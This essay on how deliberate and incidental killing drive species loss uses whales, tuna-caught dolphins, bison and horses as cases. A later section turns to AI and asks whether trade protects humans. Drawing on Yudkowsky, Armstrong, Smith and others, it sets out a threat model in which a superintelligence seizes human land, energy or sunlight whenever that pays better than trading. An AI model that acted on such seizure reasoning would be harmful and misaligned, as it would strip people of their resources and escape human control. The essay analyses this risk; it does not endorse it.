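Economic theory explains how hunting and land clearing can each destroy a species, but not how often each one does. Most estimates start from the Red List, in which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rates how close species are to extinction and records what threatens them. By 2025 it covered 172,620 species, 48,646 of them threatened.

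### How the Red List records intent

Red List assessors sort threats first by activity, such as farming, housing, mining or transport. Conservation scientists built this classification from several older schemes and tested it on 1,191 threatened bird species and 737 conservation projects. One class, biological resource use, covers hunting, gathering plants, logging and fishing. Within this class, assessors also record whether people wanted the species itself, harmed it while seeking something else, or killed it as a nuisance.

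An assessor would enter harms to elephants roughly as follows:

| Harm | Red List entry |
|---|---|
| A poacher kills an elephant for ivory | Hunting, intentional use |
| A farmer shoots a crop raider | Hunting, persecution or control |
| An elephant dies in a snare meant for antelope | Hunting, unintentional effects |
| A company clears forest for a plantation | Agriculture |
| A mine poisons a river | Pollution |

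This scheme separates poaching from farming, unlike Fraser and MacRae's four types. It does not record intent for farming or pollution, where the harm is nearly always a side effect.

Counting all the harm listed under logging as deliberate overstates how much of it is. If a company fells a rare hardwood and an owl loses its nest, both the tree and the owl appear under logging, although the company wanted only the tree.

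### Counting threatened species

In the best-known count, published in *Nature* in 2016, Sean Maxwell and colleagues studied 8,688 species that the Red List rated as threatened or near threatened. Overexploitation endangered 72 per cent of them, or 6,241 species, according to the University of Queensland's *Guns, nets and bulldozers driving species loss* (2016). Agriculture endangered 62 per cent, according to *Guns Nets and Bulldozers* (2016), a summary from the Wildlife Conservation Society, which took part in the research. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because many species face both threats.

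Logging accounted for about 4,000 of the 6,241 species, and many of those, like the owl, were harmed incidentally, so deliberate killing may be a smaller danger than it seems from these figures.

Counting only intentional use gives a much lower figure. In ten groups of species with good enough records, intentional use adds to the extinction risk of 28 to 29 per cent of threatened and near-threatened species, or about 2,800 out of 9,753. For the other seven in ten or so, the Red List has no record that people's demand for the animal or plant adds to the risk. The count excludes animals that people kill as pests, and many of the 2,800 species are probably losing habitat as well.

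People can also use a species without endangering it. Of the 10,098 species in these groups that people use, 72 per cent are listed as Least Concern, the Red List's lowest-risk category.

### Weighing the size of declines

A count of affected species gives the same weight to a species that hunters have nearly wiped out and one they occasionally shoot. Suppose farming affects eight species and shrinks each population by 5 per cent, while hunting affects three and shrinks each by 60 per cent. Farming ranks first by this count, but hunting causes much larger declines.

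Studies that weigh the damage rank land use first, the reverse of Maxwell's order. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, found that changes in land use had done the most harm on land and in fresh water since 1970, followed by direct exploitation, which includes hunting, fishing and logging. In the oceans, exploitation came first, mainly because of fishing. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022), which combined the results of studies comparing causes of loss, also ranked land and sea use change first worldwide and exploitation second, with a different order in the oceans.

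Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers group the threats. Maxwell's 62 per cent covers agriculture alone, while the later studies combine farms with towns, roads and other land uses.

Our World in Data estimates that farming takes up about 45 per cent of the world's habitable land, which excludes ice and barren ground. The open sea has not been turned into farmland, and most of the damage there comes from fishing, so it makes sense that deliberate killing matters more in the oceans than on land.

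None of these rankings shows which kind of harm is easier to stop. A good test would compare deliberate and accidental killing of the same animals, which is nearly possible with whales.

### Right whales after the end of whaling

Whalers liked North Atlantic right whales because the animals lived near the shore, floated when dead and yielded a lot of oil. Commercial hunting of the species mostly ended in the 1930s, according to ABC News' *Rare North Atlantic right whale population drops, alarming scientists* (2026). The International Whaling Commission protected humpback and blue whales in the mid-1960s. In 1982 it voted for a moratorium on all commercial whaling, including of the species that whalers were still hunting, such as minke whales. The moratorium took effect a few years later. Norway, Iceland and Japan have hunted commercially since then, but on a far smaller scale than the industrial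 fleets, which killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century.

Agreements alone did not protect whales. In the decades after the Second World War, Soviet fleets killed roughly 180,000 whales that they did not report, including right whales. Cheating became harder after 1972, when whaling countries began to place observers on one another's ships. By the time of the moratorium, whalers had also depleted most of the valuable stocks, and vegetable oils and petroleum had replaced whale oil in most of its uses, so most governments gave up little by voting to stop.

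The North Atlantic right whale has not recovered. NEPM's *North Atlantic right whale population struggles to rebound* (2026) gives an estimate of 382 living whales, seven fewer than a year earlier. The margin of error is eleven whales, so the fall may not be real. *Population size estimation of North Atlantic right whales from 1990-2024* (2025) had put the earlier figure at 384, with a likely range of 375 to 394, before scientists revised it to 389. The longer-term decline is clearer, with ABC News reporting that the population fell by about 25 per cent between 2010 and 2020, when few calves were born and many whales died.

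Fishing gear and ships now cause most North Atlantic right whale deaths. Whales swim into the ropes that connect traps on the seabed to buoys at the surface, and the rope can cut into them for months. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has counted casualties since 2017, when deaths rose sharply. NOAA Fisheries' *North Atlantic Right Whale Health Updates* (2026) lists 43 dead whales, 41 with serious injuries and 92 with lesser injuries or illness.

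The true number of deaths is probably much higher, because people find only about a third of the whales that die, according to NOAA Fisheries' *2017–2026 North Atlantic Right Whale Unusual Mortality Event*. If that share applies to these years, about 130 whales have died. Even when people find a carcass, the cause of death is not always clear. The first six entries in NOAA Fisheries' *North Atlantic Right Whale Causes of Death for Confirmed Carcasses* (2026), from April and June 2017, include one ship strike, one suspected ship strike, one entanglement and three deaths of unknown cause. Investigators couldn't examine two of those three bodies, and the third was too decomposed for them to establish a cause.

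Both right whales recorded dead so far in 2026 were young. A four-year-old male died off North Carolina in snow crab gear from Canada, and a three-year-old female died off Virginia of unknown causes, according to Global News' *Strong calving season provides glimmer of hope for endangered right whales*.

Crab fishermen catch right whales by accident, and they would set the same traps if there were no whales. They are more like the mine that pollutes a river than the plantation, because they can change their methods and still catch crabs. Ropeless traps keep the line and buoy on the seabed until the crew signals for them, although Lindsey Jones of the New England Aquarium told Global News that they need more testing. Ships can also reduce the risk to whales by slowing down. US speed limits apply in certain zones to vessels at least 65 feet long, and Jones wants them to cover smaller ones too.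 In 2022, NOAA proposed extending the limits to boats as short as 35 feet, but it withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

The United States has paused additional protections for right whales until 2028, and the House of Representatives has passed a bill, now before the Senate, to extend the pause to 2035. ABC News describes the bill as an attempt to protect commercial fishing from rules that people in the industry find burdensome.

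Protections can also end up in the wrong place. Heather Pettis, who chairs the North Atlantic Right Whale Consortium, told ABC News that warmer water had changed where the tiny animals that right whales eat are found. The whales followed their food into areas without protection from ships and fishing gear.

Right whales had 24 calves in the latest season, the most since 2009. But only 73 females are able to breed, and NOAA calculates that the population can recover only if humans cause less than one death a year.

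### Dolphins in tuna nets

Fishing crews in the eastern tropical Pacific were much more successful at reducing accidental deaths. Yellowfin tuna there often swim beneath dolphins, so crews look for dolphins to find tuna. From about 1960, they used speedboats to herd dolphins into a purse seine, a long net that closes at the bottom like a drawstring bag. The tuna stayed with the dolphins, and the crew caught both. Many dolphins tangled in the mesh and drowned. *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of 550,000 dolphin deaths in 1961.

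These deaths are incidental in a somewhat different sense from those of right whales, because the crew chases the dolphins on purpose and would find fewer tuna without them. In Quinn's terms, the fishers' agency is direct because they benefit from the dolphins' presence, even though they gain nothing from the deaths. Ballance and colleagues acknowledge that the capture is intentional but still call the dolphins bycatch, because the crew is after tuna and releases or discards the dolphins.

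Dead dolphins also slow the crew down, because someone has to pull them out of the net. Captains therefore started looking for a remedy before any public outcry. A captain from San Diego first tried the main remedy, called backdown, in 1959. Once most of the net is aboard, the ship reverses and draws the rest into a long channel. The floating edge at the far end sinks, and the dolphins near the surface go over it while the tuna stay deeper in the net. In 1971 Captain Harold Medina added a panel of finer mesh where the dolphins escape, so they were less likely to catch their fins and beaks.

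By 1975 crews were releasing about 98 per cent of the dolphins they encircled, but they encircled so many that the remaining 2 per cent was still a large number.

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which manages tuna fishing in the region, publishes yearly estimates. These figures come from IATTC's *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025):

| Year | Dolphin deaths | What changed |
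|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 21,331 | IATTC started its dolphin programme |
| 1986 | 132,169 | Highest year since 1979 |
| 1989 | 98,451 | |
| 1990 | 53,874 | US canners' pledge and dolphin-safe label |
| 1991 | 27,127 | US embargo on Mexican tuna |
| 1992 | 15,539 | Countries agreed to limits for each vessel |
| 1993 | 3,601 | Limits took effect |
| 2006 | 886 | |
| 2024 | 859 | |

The latest figures are similar. IATTC's *Review of Dolphin Mortality Limits (DMLs) for 2025 and 2026* (2026) reports 942 dolphin deaths in 2025 and 585 by late July 2026 for vessels with mortality limits.

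US law helped reduce dolphin deaths at first, but later it no longer covered much of the fleet. The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 required the industry to bring dolphin deaths close to zero, and deaths fell during the 1970s. Partly because of stricter rules in 1981, many US owners registered their ships in other countries or fished elsewhere. Foreign boats replaced them, and deaths rose again. Economists call it leakage when damage that a rule prevents in one place reappears in another.

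Congress responded by requiring, from 1984, that countries selling tuna to the United States show dolphin death rates comparable to those of the US fleet. It tightened this requirement in 1988, and also required an observer on every US vessel and banned setting nets around sundown, because nets were harder to control in the dark. In a large sample of nets set around dolphins between 1979 and 1988, the 10 per cent set at night accounted for 30 per cent of the deaths.

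Public pressure peaked at about the same time. In 1987 an activist working undercover on a Panamanian ship filmed dolphins dying in the net, and US television later broadcast the film. In April 1990, the three largest US tuna canners promised to stop buying tuna caught by encircling dolphins. Congress then reserved the dolphin-safe label for tuna from trips on which the crew had set no nets on dolphins. Foreign fleets lost most of their access to a very profitable market, and they accepted the 1992 limits in the hope of regaining it.

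Those limits changed the incentives of individual captains. Under a single quota for the whole fleet, a careless captain uses up an allowance that everyone shares, but under the 1992 agreement, a vessel that reaches its own limit has to stop setting nets on dolphins for the rest of the year. An observer now sails on every trip by a large purse seiner. In 2024 the average limit was 41 dolphins, and no vessel exceeded its limit.

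It is hard to say how much each measure contributed. Deaths fell by 84 per cent between 1989 and 1992, before the vessel limits took effect, which suggests that import rules and the loss of the US market had already changed how crews fished. Deaths fell by another 77 per cent in 1993, but the change of method may account for some of that drop, because IATTC had estimated deaths from a sample of trips until 1992 and then began adding up what observers recorded.

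Crews achieved this while still setting nets around dolphins. They did so 10,554 times in 2024 and caught 69 per cent of the fishery's yellowfin that way. No dolphins died in 96 per cent of those sets, compared with 38 per cent in 1986. Setting nets around floating objects instead would have spared the dolphins the chase, but that method catches many more young tuna and sharks.

Whether the dolphins have recovered is much less certain. By 1993 scientists estimated that the fishery had reduced northeastern offshore spotted dolphins to 19 per cent of their original number and eastern spinner dolphins to 44 per cent. Surveys between 1998 and 2000 did not find the expected recovery of about 4 per cent a year. Surveys in 2003 and 2006 gave higher numbers, but these were so uncertain that the populations might not have grown at all. There have been no estimates since.

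Repeated chases may do harm that observers on deck cannot see. Ballance and colleagues report an estimate that crews chased and encircled every dolphin in the two main species several times a year. A chase may separate mothers from calves, and since 2023 researchers have flown drones over fishing operations to find out how often this happens. Ballance and colleagues also note that paying for an observer on every large vessel leaves too little money for population surveys.

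### Who wanted the bison gone

The loss of the American bison is hard to place in either category. *Buffalo Hunt* (2011), by the economist M. Scott Taylor, estimates that 10 to 15 million bison lived on the Great Plains when large-scale killing began in the early 1870s. Hunters killed nearly all of them in just over ten years.

Taylor attributes the slaughter to a new way of tanning. Bison hides had been difficult to turn into strong leather, but around 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a method that worked. European factories needed tough leather, including for the belts that drove machines. US trade records did not list bison hides separately, so Taylor inferred their number from a rise in hide exports that cattle could not explain. He estimated that the United States exported about 6 million bison hides between 1871 and 1883.

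Three further conditions made the killing so complete. Nobody owned the herds or limited the hunt, so hunters had no more reason to hold back than fishing crews in an open-access fishery. Bison leather competed with cattle leather from around the world, so the price stayed up even when hunters sold huge numbers of hides. Bison gathered in large herds on open ground, so hunting them stayed cheap even as their numbers fell.

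An older explanation is that the US Army wanted the bison gone because the Plains tribes depended on them. Some officials liked the idea. General William Sherman suggested in 1868 that inviting sportsmen from England and America to a great hunt would keep the tribes away from land the army wanted them to leave. Columbus Delano, the interior secretary, wrote in 1873 that, given the effect on the tribes, he would not seriously regret the disappearance of the bison. The following year Congress passed a bill to protect the animals, but President Grant let it expire unsigned.

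The most famous piece of evidence is much weaker. General Philip Sheridan supposedly praised the hide hunters before the Texas legislature in 1875, but the story comes from a hunter's 1907 memoir, and historians have found no record of the speech from the time. Historians also disagree about the rest of the evidence. David Smits argued in 1994 that the army deliberately helped destroy the herds, and William Dobak replied the next year that the evidence for such a policy was thin.

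The timing supports Taylor. The army had been fighting on the Plains for years before 1871, but the mass killing began only once tanners could use the hides. Bison also vanished from the Canadian plains, where the US Army was not in charge. Hunters had reason to kill bison without orders as long as the hides sold. The wishes of men like Sherman and Delano help more to explain why nobody in the government stopped the hunt than why it happened.

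The same killing could also be deliberate towards one victim and incidental towards another. A hide hunter expropriated the bison because he wanted its skin. He may have given no thought to the families who ate bison meat, and he would have hunted the same way if nobody had lived on the Plains. For an official who hoped that hunger would force the tribes onto reservations, the purpose of the killing was to deprive them of food.

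The hunt ended mainly because almost no bison were left. Most bison alive today belong to commercial herds, whose owners have the same reason to look after them as Olson's rancher has to look after his cattle.

### Cost, monitoring and public concern

Whether the killing of wildlife was deliberate is a poor guide to how easy it was to stop. Governments ended most whaling, but they did not stop the bison hunt while it was still profitable. Accidental killing fell by more than 99 per cent in the tuna fishery, but accidents still kill right whales and the even rarer Rice's whales of the Gulf of Mexico.

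How much people lose by sparing the animals better explains which kinds of wildlife loss have been easier to stop. A tuna crew that releases its dolphins keeps its catch, and by the 1980s a country had little to lose by giving up whaling. A hide hunter who spared the bison lost his whole income. Crab fishermen and shipping companies would lose less than that, but the fishermen would have to buy new gear and the shipping companies would have to accept longer voyages, and neither would get anything in return.

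Backdown was a cheap remedy, but it was not enough by itself. Captains had used it for more than 25 years when dolphin deaths reached 132,169 in 1986. After that, careless crews could lose a market or the right to set nets around dolphins.

Such penalties depend on knowing who did the killing. IATTC had to follow only 1,052 trips by large purse seiners in 2024, and one captain is responsible for each dolphin that dies in a net. A right whale may carry rope for months before anyone finds it, and thousands of boats fish along its route. Jones told NEPM that scientists see more than 90 per cent of right whales in surveys each year, so they know how many there are, but they often can't tell whose rope or ship killed one.

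Public concern helped the dolphins because shoppers could refuse the tuna. In 2022 Seafood Watch, a consumer guide from the Monterey Bay Aquarium, advised shoppers to avoid American lobster because of the risk to right whales, and the supermarket chain Whole Foods stopped buying Maine lobster for a time. But Maine's lobster industry had strong support from the state's politicians, whereas by 1990 the crews still setting nets on dolphins were foreign and had little support in Congress. Shoppers would find it hard to boycott ships at all, because ships carry so many different goods.

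Rules that would count as a success in the tuna fishery could still let the right whale die out, because so few right whales are left. The 859 dolphin deaths in 2024 came to no more than 0.04 per cent of any of the main populations for which IATTC has estimates, while a single death removes about 0.26 per cent of all right whales.

Four cases are too few to determine how much each of these factors matters. Law, technology, prices and public opinion often changed within a few years of one another, and nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1990s without the canners' pledge. The cases are also far from typical, because they involve large mammals that many people care about and that someone eventually counted, whereas few people would notice the loss of a beetle.

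They also leave out land conversion, which does more damage on land than any other cause. A plantation company has no equivalent of backdown or a slower ship, so we can learn little from the dolphin case about what would make it spare a forest.

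## Why gains from trade protect only parties worth dealing with

A plantation company might spare a forest if its inhabitants could sell the company something worth more than the crop. Some people hope that humans could similarly protect themselves from a superintelligence by being useful to it. They usually appeal to comparative advantage, the ability to make something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would. The English economist David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is worse at making everything.

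### Hotdogs and buns

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) illustrates Ricardo's result with two imaginary countries, then argues that the result does nothing to protect people from a superintelligence.

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hotdog, so it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs. Both countries gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog.

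Suppose Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. Now suppose Freedonia trades Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

Even if Sylvania were ten times slower at both jobs, it would still give up 1.5 buns for each hotdog it made, so the same exchange would benefit both sides. This is why the result seems reassuring to people who expect AI to outperform them at everything.

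### When taking pays better than trading

Ricardo's result depends on each side keeping its land and labour whether or not it trades, so that the worst Freedonia can do to Sylvania is stop buying its hotdogs. Trading also has to take little time. If Freedonia spent more than an hour agreeing a price and fetching the hotdogs, it would do better to make its own.

A stronger party may be able to seize a weaker party's resources instead of trading with it or leaving it alone. If Freedonia could take Sylvania's fields without a fight, and using them saved it two hours of work, it would gain more from taking them than from trading, even though Sylvania would still have a comparative advantage in hotdogs.

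On trade grounds alone, a stronger party that can take whatever it likes will spare a weaker one only if

Q − D ≥ R

where

- Q is the value to the stronger party of what the weaker party produces;
- D is the cost of dealing with the weaker party, including explaining the work and checking it;
- R is what the land, food and energy that the weaker party uses would yield in another use.

A landholder deciding whether to convert habitat makes much the same comparison. Anything that makes the resources harder or more expensive to seize helps the weaker party, as it did when American settlers bought land to avoid a war.

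Suppose people's work is worth 50 to a stronger party (Q), dealing with them costs 10 (D), and their land, food and energy would yield 30 elsewhere (R). The stronger party keeps them, because Q − D is 40, which is more than 30. If someone then finds a use for the land that raises R to 45, the stronger party does better without them, even though they work as well as ever. The same happens if R stays at 30 but a machine can do their work for 35. Their work is then worth at most 35 to the stronger party, so Q − D falls to 25.

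### Horses after the motor vehicle

Both changes happened to horses in the United States. The number of horses peaked at about 20 million between 1910 and 1920, according to *Pasture Prime*, an overview of the horse industry from Farmer Mac, a company that finances farm loans. With mules included, the total fell by about 87 per cent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958.

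Engines reduced the value of a horse's work. The economist Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, republished 2026), adds that the resources horses used became more valuable elsewhere. Feed was getting cheaper, but stables took up city land and horses took up people's time. Horses lost their jobs even though they kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, which was still what they did best.

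The decline in horses took nearly 40 years, longer than most horses live, so owners could have brought it about largely by breeding fewer. The counts don't show how many owners slaughtered their animals, though people often say that the horses went to the glue factory.

Horse numbers later rose again because people wanted horses for riding and other recreation. Kilby (2007), in *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*, put the total at about ten million. The US Department of Agriculture counted 4,028,827 horses and ponies that same year, but it included only those on farms. By 2012 the farm count had fallen to 3,621,348. Horses were lucky that people enjoyed riding them, because comparative advantage did not guarantee them a second use.

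The comparison between horses and people is limited because a horse owned neither itself nor its pasture and could not refuse a bad deal. Ricardo's result therefore never applied to horses. Human workers whose labour loses its value may still have savings, property and a vote.

### Energy and sunlight

Stuart Armstrong argues that trade helps only those who already have such protection. In his example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes one video and swaps it for two hamburgers, he gets them for half the energy he would have needed to make them. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers instead of 20 to make the video.

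Both sides gain from the trade, but the AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make one. So it would much rather have the person's energy than his videos.

Armstrong calculates that if the person could make 100 videos a day and the world lasted only one day, the AI would try to seize his energy even if it had only a one in 50,000 chance of success. That figure seems too low, because the AI would also lose the day's trade if it failed. Trading for 100 videos saves the AI 1,000 joules, while a successful seizure brings in a million, so it breaks even at about a one in 1,000 chance. Trade still gives the person little protection at that level, and Armstrong points out that the break-even chance falls further as the AI becomes more efficient or has longer to use the energy it seizes.

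Strong countries don't usually invade weak ones for their resources, even though they could often win. Armstrong argues that a country is rarely better than another at everything, and hardly ever by a wide margin. Much of a country's value also lies in its people and infrastructure, so an invader would have to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. Wars are costly too, and governments have to persuade their own citizens to fight them. None of these restraints need apply to a superintelligence that wants only energy.

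Yudkowsky applies a similar argument to sunlight, in answer to people who think superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines one that builds a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that captures all of its light. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 ten-billionths. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can afford to, and that a superintelligence with no interest in people likewise wouldn't give up even a tiny amount of light for them.

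Building the shell would be incidental displacement, since the builder would make the same plan if Earth were lifeless. People might offer to work in exchange for sunlight, but Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault might enjoy the cookie that much and still refuse, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence would accept the offer only if people could use Earth's sunlight to make more of what it wanted than it could make with the same light. Earth's small share of the sunlight doesn't help people's case, because it limits what they can make as well as what the light is worth.

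Yudkowsky thinks Europeans in America faced a similar choice, because they did not necessarily value the labour of Native Americans more than the land. This depended on what each European wanted. Fur traders relied on Native American hunters, but a settler who wanted a farm did not need them.

The argument assumes that some superintelligence will want all the light it can get. Yudkowsky expects this because AI companies compete for profit, so a company whose AI was content with a solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. This is a prediction about how companies will train AI, so Ricardo's economics can't show whether it is right.

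Yudkowsky also estimates that everyone alive could run on 800 gigawatts, or about 100 watts each. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food would take far more because crops waste most of the light. A superintelligence that valued human labour could therefore keep its workers alive on much less light than Earth gets now. Trade might then save people, but not the rest of the planet. A superintelligence might also spare Earth for a reason other than trade, such as caring a little about people.

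### Jobs when computing power is scarce

Smith is more hopeful because he thinks AI will be scarce. He describes technologists who expect human wages to fall below what people need to live on, much as horses' work stopped being worth the cost of feeding and housing them. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. But each use of AI takes computing power, and the world has a limited amount of it at any time.

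Suppose that in an hour, a certain amount of computing power could do $1,000 worth of a doctor's work or $2,000 worth of an engineer's. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour and would be much less useful as an engineer. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If they swap jobs, they produce little more than $1,000. So it is worth hiring the human doctor, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

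Smith argues that a society with more AI will also be richer and find more valuable things for AI to do, so using it for a routine appointment will still mean giving up something better. Smith is replying to the common objection that computing power will become so cheap that nobody needs to ration it. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that people will still have work because AI is limited by computing power, while people are limited by time.

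Smith's argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people, and energy isn't one because people need it too. Smith accepts that if anyone could cheaply turn more energy into computing power, it could become profitable to let people starve to run more AI. He mentions that growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He doubts that governments would let this happen with AI. He also thinks energy may not be the main obstacle to making more chips, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

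The blogger Steve Newman (2024), in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, raises several objections:

- People may do worse work with the same materials, so a customer may not want a human surgeon or van driver at any price.
- Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it.
- The jobs left for people may change faster than they can retrain.

The first two objections concern Q and D. A human surgeon occupies an operating theatre and puts the patient at risk, which reduces the value of the work even if the surgeon charges nothing. The time spent explaining a job matters more as the AI gets faster, because the AI could do more other work in that time.

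Newman asked Smith a more basic question in emails that he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Why would someone who cared only about output feed and house people at all, when the same resources could build more chip factories? A shortage of computing power makes human labour more valuable, which raises Q, but it also makes it more profitable to turn farmland and electricity into computing power, which raises R. In the short run, nobody can build factories fast enough for this to matter much. Over decades, the outcome depends on how cheaply energy and land can be converted into computing power.

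Smith said he didn't know whether that would happen, and it depended on the technology. He and Newman agreed that people would have plenty of work if there were a natural limit on making AI, or if governments imposed one by restricting the energy that data centres use. Without such a limit, governments could share out the wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources and paying the income to the public. Smith added that people would need none of this if humans still had skills that AI lacked.

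When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need. Such laws would give people the kind of guarantee that Armstrong thinks has to come before trade. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that AI might demand ownership of its own resources.

Having work also doesn't guarantee a living. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Sylvania can sell its hotdogs even if the buns it gets in return are too few to feed everyone. Smith cites an economic model by Korinek and Suh in which wages fall suddenly, though not to zero, once machines can do the last task that only people could do.

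### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disagrees with the usual explanation that ants have nothing we want or that we could simply take it. Ants could clean inside pipes, chase other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks or look for leaks behind walls. People can't take this work by force, because killing the ants yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

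Grace estimates that hiring a colony of a million ants would cost $5 a day. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million need 2 kilograms, or around $3 of sugar. She adds the rest because the ants might want more than they could get by foraging.

She estimates what ants could do for the money from how long meat ants take to strip a carcass. If they strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, they remove about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so a colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day. A human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, and cleaning floors is one of the jobs at which ants have the least advantage over people.

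Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. Nobody can explain a job to ants or offer them a wage, and they may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Their work might be valuable, but dealing with them is too difficult to meet the condition above. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't prevent a superintelligence from trading with us.

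Grace herself raises the main difficulty with this argument. Ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. At that point we would be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if they could talk. She replies that AI may become very powerful well before then, in which case people would still be useful for some niche tasks for a while.

Her estimate also covers the ants' food but not the ground under their nest. A builder who could talk to ants might offer them honey to leave a plot rather than poison them. Grace uses a similar example to show how little communication a useful deal needs. The deal would save the ants' lives, but the builder would still build his house, and the ants would have to live somewhere else.

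### Birds that lead people to honey

The greater honeyguide, a wild bird of sub-Saharan Africa, does communicate with people well enough to trade with them. It eats beeswax and knows where bees nest, but the bees can sting it to death. It calls to people and flies from tree to tree until it reaches a nest. The people drive off the bees with smoke, cut the nest open and take the honey, leaving wax for the bird. Nobody trains the honeyguides or forces them to help. People could not learn where the nests are by capturing the bird, just as the caravans Leeson describes could not steal rubber that nobody had collected.

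The Yao people of northern Mozambique attract honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds understood this call as an invitation. Spottiswoode walked with two Yao honey-hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each. On each search, a loudspeaker played one of three sounds every seven seconds: the honey-hunting call, ordinary human words or the sounds of a dove.

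| Sound played | Chance that a honeyguide led the way | Chance of finding a nest this way |
|---|---|---|
| Honey-hunting call | 66% | 54% |
| Other human or animal sounds | About 33% | 17% |

The experiment was small, but the researchers also followed ordinary honey hunts. Honeyguides led people to at least one nest on 73 of 97 hunts, according to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*. The results support Grace's claim that trade needs little shared language.

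People decide how much wax honeyguides get. The Yao put it out for the birds, sometimes on a bed of leaves. Hadza honey-hunters in Tanzania bury or burn much of it because they believe a hungry bird will lead them to another bees' nest. Brian Wood, an anthropologist who studies the Hadza, told VOA that the relationship has "elements of both mutualism and manipulation".

The partnership between honey-hunters and honeyguides lasts only while people want the birds' help. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation*, a review by van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues (2022), reports that honey-hunting with honeyguides has disappeared from many parts of Africa. In some places people turned to beekeeping or other sources of sugar, and in others conservationists removed the honey-hunters from national parks. Where people stopped following the birds generations ago, many honeyguides reportedly no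 longer try to guide anyone.

People sometimes continue a practice even when it earns them little or no money. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025), in *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, interviewed 80 honey-hunters, of whom 77 used honeyguides. Only 12 of the 79 who answered a question about selling honey relied significantly on sales, and most people hunted honey for recreation. The researchers recruited honey-hunters through a radio advertisement, so the figures don't show how common the practice is nationally.

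Honeyguides can survive the end of the trade much more easily than horses could, since people still had to feed horses they no longer needed. Honeyguides also eat insects and find their own food, and the Red List rates them as Least Concern.

The trade does much less to protect the land where honeyguides live. In Mozambique's Niassa Special Reserve, about 500 honey-hunters collect about 14,000 litres of honey a year with the birds' help, three-quarters of their harvest, according to Mongabay's *Birds guide honey hunters to most of their harvest in Mozambican reserve* (2025). The honey was worth more than $40,000 in 2023, or about $80 for each hunter, a useful sum where most people live on less than $2 a day. But the reserve covers 4.2 million hectares, so the honey brings in about one cent per hectare. Even if the hunters use just a hundredth of the reserve, the honey earns about $1 per hectare,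 less than a landholder would earn from almost any crop.

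## Bargaining over side effects when the victims cannot pay

Honeyguides have a service to offer people, though it is worth too little to save a forest. A party with nothing to offer might still protect itself by paying the stronger party to do less damage. For example, villagers downstream of a mine could offer to buy it a filter. The theory that such deals work well assumes that the victims have money and that the stronger party will keep its word.

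### Coase's rancher and farmer

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase imagined a cattle rancher and a farmer on neighbouring land with no fence between them. The cattle stray and destroy crops, which sell for $1 a ton.

| Steers in the herd | Crops lost each year | Loss added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

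Coase doesn't say how much a steer earns, so suppose it is $2.50 a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he keeps two steers, because a third would earn him $2.50 and cost $3 in compensation.

Now suppose the rancher owes the farmer nothing and has room for three steers. The farmer will pay up to $3 to get rid of the third one, and the rancher will accept anything above $2.50, so the rancher again ends up with two. The farmer won't pay enough to remove the second steer, which does only $2 of damage.

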